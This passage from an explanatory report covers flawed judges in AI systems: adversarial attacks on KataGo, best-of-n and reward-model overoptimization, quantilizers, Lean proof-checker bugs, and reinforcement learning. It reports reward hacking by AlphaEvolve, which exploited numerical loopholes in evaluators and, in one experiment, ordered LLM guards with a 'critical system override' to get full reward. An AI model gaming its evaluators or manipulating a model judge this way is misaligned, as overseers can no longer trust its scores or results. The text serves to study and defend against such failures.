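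The defenses did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary without exposing it to the intermediate versions from the nine rounds. It beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. They also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move but did much worse against deeper search, probably because the mistake becomes apparent within a few moves.

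Training against known attacks took little computation in the nine-round experiment, but finding those attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if researchers can find a way to generate them with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy.

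The network's design may matter too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. This was measured on 24 existing games, not with an adversary trained against the new network, and KataGo's first defense had also looked good against the old adversary. KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that the official run had moved to transformer models. Tseng and colleagues' result shows that a transformer doesn't remove the flaw by itself, but their model was a much weaker player than KataGo, so the new KataGo models still need to be tested against a freshly trained adversary.

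## Picking the best of many answers with a learned reward model

The adversary that beat KataGo needed long training to find the judge's mistakes, but a much simpler process called best-of-n can also find such mistakes. It draws n answers from a language model, scores each one with a judge and returns the highest-scoring one. The judge is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is.

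### One prompt, n answers

The language model answers the same prompt n times, independently and with enough randomness that the answers differ. A reward model then scores the answers, and the system selects the highest-scoring one without changing the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It also warns that if the reward model is flawed, choosing the top scorer can make reward hacking worse.

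Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt, A and B, and pick the better one. Training adjusts the scores *r* to fit those choices, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. This doesn't change which answer is selected, but it means that comparisons alone don't determine where to set a gate's threshold.

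### Math verifiers in 2021

For questions with known answers, a judge can learn from right and wrong solutions instead. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), using GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a GPT-3 model on 7,500 of the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labeled every solution by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest.

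With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. With little training data, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorized the right answers before it learned to recognize sound reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the proposer for only two passes over the data. With more training, its single best guess kept improving, but its solutions became too alike. The share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries, which is the candidate recall that limited Watson, dropped sharply.

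A large proposer with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge that takes little computation, but it led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of a good solution instead of checking the reasoning.

Their test of larger samples supports that suspicion. The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose until it had about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, although the verifier and the problems stayed the same. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer raised accuracy, since the others can outvote a wrong solution that ranks first. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

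These models are weak by today's standards, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K for ordinary best-of-n.

### A gold model in place of people

Open-ended requests don't have answer keys as math problems do, so checking whether higher scores still mean better answers would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. Best-of-n then selected answers using a small model's scores, and the gold model measured how good the selected answers were.

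They plotted this true quality against how far selection had moved the system from the original language model. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new system is than the old one to give the answers it gives. For best-of-n they used the formula

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms. To see where it comes from, rank every possible answer by score and let *u* be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n makes an answer at position *u* more likely by a factor of *n* · *u*^(*n*−1). The average logarithm of that factor over the answers it selects is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Ten candidates give a distance of 1.4, a thousand give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.0, so each further step takes many more candidates.

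With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 147 candidates, and the gain falls to zero at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million.

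Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, and the quality of its selected answers peaked at almost the same distance as for a smaller proposer.

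When they used the reward model to train the language model, the results fit a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Training with the reward model moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the pressure that the two methods apply.

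The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it does not reproduce the errors of human raters, who may choose an answer that only looks good. The gold and proxy models were also the same kind of network, so they may share mistakes that people would not make.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the judge's scores is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random error, and both quality and error are normally distributed. Reddy and Karmakar prove that the expected gain from selection is then the gain from a perfect judge multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. The best of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains about 1.25 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, adding candidates always increases the expected gain, but more slowly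 than it would with a perfect judge.

Gao and colleagues think that at high scores, selection pushes answers beyond the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

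A judge can overrate an answer even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Reddy and Karmakar had a language model try to persuade another model to give higher scores, and it failed. But when they searched a bank of ordinary, honest answers for the ones the judge overrated most, those answers scored 0.53 above their true quality on average.

### Later corrections to the formulas

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* is only an upper limit on the distance. If a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time once *n* is moderately large. The true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when the *n* outputs are unlikely to include duplicates, which is typical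 of long answers but not of yes-or-no questions.

Gao and colleagues had found no clear law for how much the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Moving further from the original model is pointless once *K* exceeds log *M*, because the data can't identify better answers out there.

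To test this, they repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. As they increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √log *M*. For the smallest reward model, a plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √*M*. This 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √log *M* by only 40%, so a developer can't expect to get a robust judge from preference data alone.

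### When wrong answers have the longer tail

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a more exact account for questions that have right answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups matter when there are few candidates, but with many, the outcome depends on how often each group produces very high scores (the upper tails).

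Suppose right answers have scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, wrong answers have μw and σw, and both follow normal distributions. The highest of *n* scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log *n*) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the right answers lead at first and the wrong ones gradually catch up. They draw level when

μc + σc√(2 log *n*) = μw + σw√(2 log *n*)

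Solving for *n* gives the crossover:

*n*\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With a gap of 1 between the means and σc = 1, the crossover is at about 259 candidates if σw is 1.3, but at about 7 if σw is 1.5. A modest increase in the spread of the wrong answers' scores can therefore turn a sample of 100 from safe to far too large.

The formula is a leading-order estimate, which means that it keeps only the largest term. It leaves out how common right answers are, and it overstates how high the top score gets in samples of realistic size. It also marks the point where the wrong answers catch up, and accuracy starts falling before then. Yano and colleagues found that it matched the best number of candidates well in their simulations, but it can be far off. For σw = 1.3, with half of all candidates right, direct calculation gives:

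| Candidates drawn | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 259 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

Accuracy peaks at 15 to 20 candidates, far below 259. For σw = 1.5 it peaks at about five, close to the estimate of seven. Accuracy falls after the peak because a very high score is weaker evidence that an answer is right than a fairly high one. If the means are 1 and 0 and σw is 1.3, an answer that scores 2.5 has a 73% chance of being right, and one that scores 5 has a 42% chance.

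If right answers' scores have both a higher mean and a wider spread than wrong answers' scores, accuracy keeps rising toward 100% as more candidates are sampled. If they have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy first falls and then rises. Even when more sampling helps, improvement is slow with an imperfect judge, because the chance of failure shrinks only as a power of the number of candidates, *n*. With a perfect judge, it shrinks exponentially in *n*.

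Yano and colleagues then used six leading reward models to score 10,000 existing answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, in mathematics and programming. Right answers had a higher mean score, but wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as the number of answers grows. As with KataGo, an ordinary test would miss this danger because it mostly compares typical right answers with typical wrong ones. A judge that runs the program or checks the proof avoids the problem to the extent that its test captures what makes an answer right.

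### A limit on how far selection can go

Best-of-n can return only an answer that the proposer drew, however bad the judge is. If one draw produces a particular output with probability *p*, then the probability that at least one of *n* independent draws produces it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *n* · *p*. The probability that the system returns that output is therefore also at most *n* · *p*.

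Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output, assuming that no two outputs tie. It is *F*^*n* − (*F* − *p*)^*n*, where *F* is the chance that a random draw scores no higher than that output. When the judge gives the output the highest score of all, *F* is 1 and the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the *n* · *p* limit is nearly exact in the worst case, where the highest-scoring output is rare and terrible.

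The same argument covers a category of outputs, such as all answers that contain working malware. If the proposer writes one of these once in a million draws, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10,000 requests, even if the judge was built to pick malware. This is an advantage over using the judge for training, which has no such limit because each update starts from an already altered model.

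How useful the limit is depends on *p*. If a fault appears in 1% of draws, *n* · *p* with 100 candidates is 1, which rules nothing out, and the true worst case is 63%. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service that answers ten million requests could return 1,000 harmful answers. Developers also can't easily confirm that *p* is one in a million, because they would need millions of samples and a reliable way to recognize the bad ones.

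The limit also weakens when a system selects repeatedly. An agent that picks the best of ten options at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times more likely than it would be under the proposer alone. Selecting once among ten complete plans limits the factor to ten.

The same limit applies to good outputs as to bad ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* illustrates this with a model that imitates good human behavior. A single sample from it is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Drawing more samples makes both more likely.

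### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is designed to limit this amplification. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed it in 2015. The designer chooses a fraction *q* and a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The system ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top *q*, weighted by how likely each action is in the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

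The proof is short. Picking from the top tenth makes an action at most ten times as likely as before. If every action *a* has some hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, then

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

where *p* is the base probability and *P* is the quantilizer's. Nobody has to know what the costs are. *Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick from a large enough heap is very likely safe, but a determined search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from in the first place.

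Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with *n* in place of 1/*q*. Taylor showed that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score among methods with the same limit on expected harm. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each make an action up to ten times more likely, but by the judge's score, best-of-10's pick beats a fresh draw 91% of the time and the quantilizer's pick does so 95% of the time. A system can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 candidates and choosing at random from the 100 with the highest scores. An output of probability *p* then has at most a 10*p* chance of being returned, compared with up to 1,000*p* if the system took the top scorer. However, the system will usually not return the best candidate, even when the judge has identified it correctly.

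The guarantee has other gaps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions, where the factors multiply as they do for an agent that selects at every step. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. In the base distribution, equally large benefits might then offset large costs, and a quantilizer could multiply the costs without keeping the benefits.

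*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee is the best available if the judge may overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution is safe. Carey also shows that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then taking the highest-scoring action gives no comparable protection, because the system may still settle on a single action that the judge badly overrates. The post *when to use quantilization* adds the assumption that the people who supply the examples do not often commit a failure themselves, even if they forget to mention it in the objective.

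Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks where the stated objective was flawed. In a pinball game, for example, a system trained to maximize the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than the score-maximizing system in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human play in only one, a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These small experiments suggest that much of a quantilizer's safety comes from the imitation, and that a cautious designer may lose little by leaving out the optimization.

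### Stopping early and penalizing unfamiliar answers

Drawing fewer candidates is a simpler way to limit pressure. Cobbe and colleagues generally used 100, although performance peaked at 400, because 100 gave most of the benefit with much less computation. But the best number varies by problem, and finding it normally requires known answers.

Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover without knowing which answers are right. As the scores come in, their method fits two overlapping bell curves to them, treats the higher curve as the right answers and the lower one as the wrong answers, and calculates the crossover from the two. It considers stopping only when the lower group has the wider spread and the system has drawn at least 32 candidates. With a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, the method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n on the affected questions and used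 fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where more sampling would have kept helping. It also relies on the judge scoring right answers higher on average, and if wrong answers usually score higher, it mistakes them for the right ones.

Regularized selection keeps the large sample but changes how the system chooses from it. One version picks an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers better odds. Aouad and colleagues tried this and found the same slow growth with preference data as for best-of-n, so softer selection did not overcome a shortage of data. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead applies pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle that lowers the scores of options whose value is uncertain. Accuracy on GSM8K then kept improving as the sample grew. Too much pessimism, however, can reject answers that are better because they are slightly unusual.

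Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the choice of method depends on what developers want to maximize. Earlier theory measured the average true quality of the selected answers and found that best-of-n fell short. Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, or how often the selected answer beats another in a direct comparison, because this is closer to how reward models are trained. By that measure, several of the proposed replacements are provably worse than they need to be. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking, but they offer a variant that provably prevents reward hacking without losing statistical efficiency.

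Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile for advanced AI, because it restricts a system's planning and execution across the board and significantly reduces performance. This objection is strong as long as more selection still improves true quality. Past the peak in true quality, a limit does not reduce quality, because further selection makes the answers worse. The peak is hard to locate because the judge's scores keep rising on both sides of it. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the judge, which the models they tested were not.

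## Programs and proof checkers as judges of AI-generated mathematics

In mathematics, a fixed program can often replace a noisy learned judge. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. A short program can count the points and test every triple. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for tasks like this. Its proposer is a language model that writes programs, and its judge is another program, the evaluator, which the user normally supplies.

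### How AlphaEvolve searches

A run starts with a few simple programs. The evaluator runs each one and scores the result. The language model then receives some of the best programs and writes altered versions, the evaluator scores those, and the cycle repeats. The language model doesn't change during the run, so only the programs improve.

Most of these programs search for a mathematical object rather than writing one down directly. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. This saves money but also puts much more optimization pressure on the evaluator.

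Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several, though they give no exact count. In 11 dimensions, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around and touch a central one from 592 to 593. On a 64-by-64 grid, it found 112 points, no three of which form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 and spent months looking for 112. AlphaEvolve needed a few days and some advice about the likely symmetry of the answer.

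It also failed often. It found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture or to several other well-known conjectures that the team hoped to refute. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and experts in a problem's field got much better results than other users.

### Loopholes in the evaluators

Some programs got high scores without solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the evaluator estimated some integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that made the estimates badly wrong and got an impossibly high score. An evaluator that samples points to test whether a function is positive can also miss negative values between those points.

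Rounding and degenerate shapes also caused trouble. One problem was to determine whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Small numerical errors could have allowed nearly parallel cylinders to pass, so the team required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. Another problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. Moving corners very close together would make their distances nearly equal, so the evaluator divided each corner's error by the square of the shortest side.

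In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's evaluator included a language model. AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, each played by a small model, to find the door hiding $110. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, but this earned only $83 on average because the guards couldn't follow the convoluted questions. It then tried prompts that manipulated the guards, and finally got the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" and ordering them to tell the truth. Reward hacking was the better strategy because the evaluator didn't fully reward a correct answer.

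### From flaw to repair in one problem

The clearest repair concerns triangles in networks. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can contain, given its share of all possible links. If a network is split into two equal halves, with every possible link between the halves and none within them, it has about half of all possible links and no triangles. With three equal parts linked the same way, it has about two-thirds of the possible links and two-ninths of the possible triangles.

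AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area was better.

But the true minimum bulges above the straight line between the two networks described above. Halfway between them, at 7/12 of the links, the line is at 1/9, or about 0.111, while every large network with that many links has a triangle share of at least about 0.119. AlphaEvolve therefore got credit for networks that cannot exist. It placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its score beat the true optimum.

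The repair relies on the facts that removing links never adds triangles and that the minimum share of triangles grows at most three times as fast as the share of links. Each proposed network therefore sets an upper limit on the minimum everywhere else, with a flat line to its left and a line of slope 3 to its right. The new evaluator uses the lowest of these limits at each point. At 7/12, the two networks give limits of 0.25 and 0.222, so it uses 0.222. This is still above the true minimum, but AlphaEvolve can now lower it only by supplying a real network that is closer to the minimum. With this evaluator, its results converged to the correct curve.

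The team recognized the false score because another mathematician had already proved the optimum. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the true optimum can look like a new record. A surprising score may also be genuine. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the team believed was the complete answer. When they inspected its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions.

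### Recommended repairs

Georgiev and colleagues stress the need to design evaluators carefully, and their experiments show several ways to do so. Exact fractions are slower than ordinary computer arithmetic but leave no rounding errors to exploit. Limiting candidates to simple forms, such as step functions with fixed step widths, makes them easier to measure correctly. An evaluator can also use a coarse test during the search and a finer one on the final results. When searching for the largest sofa that fits around a set of corners, the team counted only the parts of each candidate that provably stayed inside the corridor, so any remaining error made the score too low.

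Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, describes three risks and recommends ways to address them. If the score combines several parts, AlphaEvolve may improve one and ignore the rest, so users should give that part less weight. If breaking a rule only lowers the score, AlphaEvolve may break it anyway, so users should raise the penalty substantially and, if that fails, state in the prompt that such solutions are invalid. If AlphaEvolve finds inputs that produce falsely high scores, users should fix the random seeds and test the best solutions on held-out data.

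The guide also recommends blocking code that could reach the operating system and checking that AlphaEvolve changed only the part of the program it was allowed to. Users should run each program twice to see whether the output is the same. If a program finishes in microseconds, it has probably stored the answer in advance.

Finally, the guide suggests hiding the scoring code from the language model. This prevents the model from reading the code for loopholes, but it can still learn from the scores. The adversary that beat KataGo did so without seeing the network's weights. Testing the highest-scoring candidates on new data is more reliable than hiding the code, provided the new test doesn't have the same flaw.

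### From tested cases to proof

An evaluator can measure accurately and still test less than its designers want. In one Olympiad problem, the goal is to cover a square grid with as few tiles as possible while leaving one empty cell in each row and column. AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that worked for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve's method was optimal for those sizes but unreliable for others.

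No number of tests can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. In a study of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many large prime numbers. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof of a formula for the construction's size. For three dimensions, AlphaProof then turned the proof into code for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the study's mathematicians checked them by hand.

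### Why the proposer needs no trust

A Lean proof is an expression built from small steps, each with a rule that determines what it proves. To prove "A and B", for example, the expression must contain a proof of A and a proof of B. A small program called the kernel applies these rules to the whole expression and compares the result with the theorem's statement. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

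Whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how persuasive it looks. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that even the part of Lean that prepares proofs for the kernel is "untrusted by design". An attacker could bypass that part, so the kernel has to reject every bad proof by itself.

Repeated tries can get a bad candidate past a judge that sometimes errs, but if the error rate is zero, even a billion tries won't help. Developers can therefore search or train against a correct kernel as hard as they like. But the kernel accepts only proofs with every step written out, so it can't check a sound argument that nobody has formalized.

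### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program, and language models have become good at finding its bugs. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that a user had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The false proof hid an invalid expression in parameters that the kernel dropped without checking when it processed certain nested data types. According to Lean's release notes, the same trick could prove any theorem.

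The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker written by someone else in another language. Nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's. Its developers had just fixed it, but Kumar had used an outdated copy. The proof exploited both bugs with the same expression. A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Paulson adds that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. A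 second checker helps, but its errors are not fully independent of the first one's.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, can also make Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof.

Lean's developers responded with checkers that have their own correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

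In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised that work, reports never having seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. AlphaEvolve, in contrast, exploited loopholes in its evaluators without being asked. One likely reason for the difference is that AlphaEvolve's evaluators gave partial credit, so a search could move toward a loophole in small steps, while Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof.

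### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false when all three are zero.

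This mistake is fairly harmless, because a correct kernel will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is much more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one when stating the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. His version replaced an exact equation with a subtraction of this kind, so 3 + 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six kernels he used correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true.

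Real projects have had related problems. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a "full" formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reviewer pointed out that a comment in the code labeled the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, as a stub. Members of the Lean community say they often have to point out that someone has changed a theorem's statement or assumed extra axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so adding the right one makes any theorem easy to prove. One remedy they suggest is to write the statement in a separate file beforehand and use a tool called Comparator to check submissions against it.

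In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

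### Checking the major proofs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written its results fully in Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch wouldn't undermine the Lean proof, but the kernel's approval would be little evidence for the argument that people read. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, though this doesn't prevent a person from carefully checking one short statement.

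Running the judge can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked Buzzard to examine the code. His computer ran out of memory, and he refused to say anything about the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The Riemann hypothesis was the largest test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) compares the checks that followed with four questions Buzzard had published eight days earlier. Buzzard wanted to know if the code compiles, if it really proves the formal statement, if that statement means the same as the version mathematicians use, and if the proof exploits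 a kernel bug.

The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code independently, and Lean users ran con-leche on it. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Nobody had to understand the proof first, and the certificate doesn't show why the hypothesis is true.

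### What people still have to check

For the Riemann hypothesis, an exact judge spared people nearly all of the checking. They had to trust the checkers and a statement that other people had written before the proof existed, but they could accept the proof without trusting Claude or reading 17 million lines.

In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. This left people a lot to check, because the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group that belongs on the list, because if they did, the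 theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But if a definition were too broad and let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof.

Checking the proof with more kernels would not catch that mistake, so somebody has to read the definitions. It also matters who wrote them, because a proposer that also writes the statement can make its own task easier without breaking any of the kernel's rules. In AlphaEvolve, the whole evaluator serves as the statement, and each loophole in it was a difference between what the team wrote and what they meant.

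## Training a model on its judge's verdicts

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a run, so finding a loophole in one evaluator does not make it more likely to exploit the next. Reinforcement learning removes this protection because it uses the judge's scores to change the proposer. Developers train most leading language models this way, with reward models, software tests or other language models as judges.

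### How scores change the model

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that answers scoring above the average for that prompt become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

If a flaw in the judge gives some kind of answer an undeservedly high score, training makes the model produce more answers of that kind, which gives training more of them to reinforce. Suppose one answer in a million exploits such a flaw, and each round of training doubles the odds of producing one. About half of all answers exploit the flaw after 20 rounds, and more than 99% do after 27. Best-of-100 sampling could raise the share to at most one in 10,000. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it, but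 a large run draws so many answers that even rare exploits are likely to turn up.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

average score − *λ* · KL

where KL is the same measure of distance that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This does limit how common an exploit can become, though only loosely. If scores run from 0 to 1, the model that maximizes this objective gives no answer more than e^(1/*λ*) times its original probability. That factor is about 22,000 for *λ* = 0.1 and 485 million for *λ* = 0.05.

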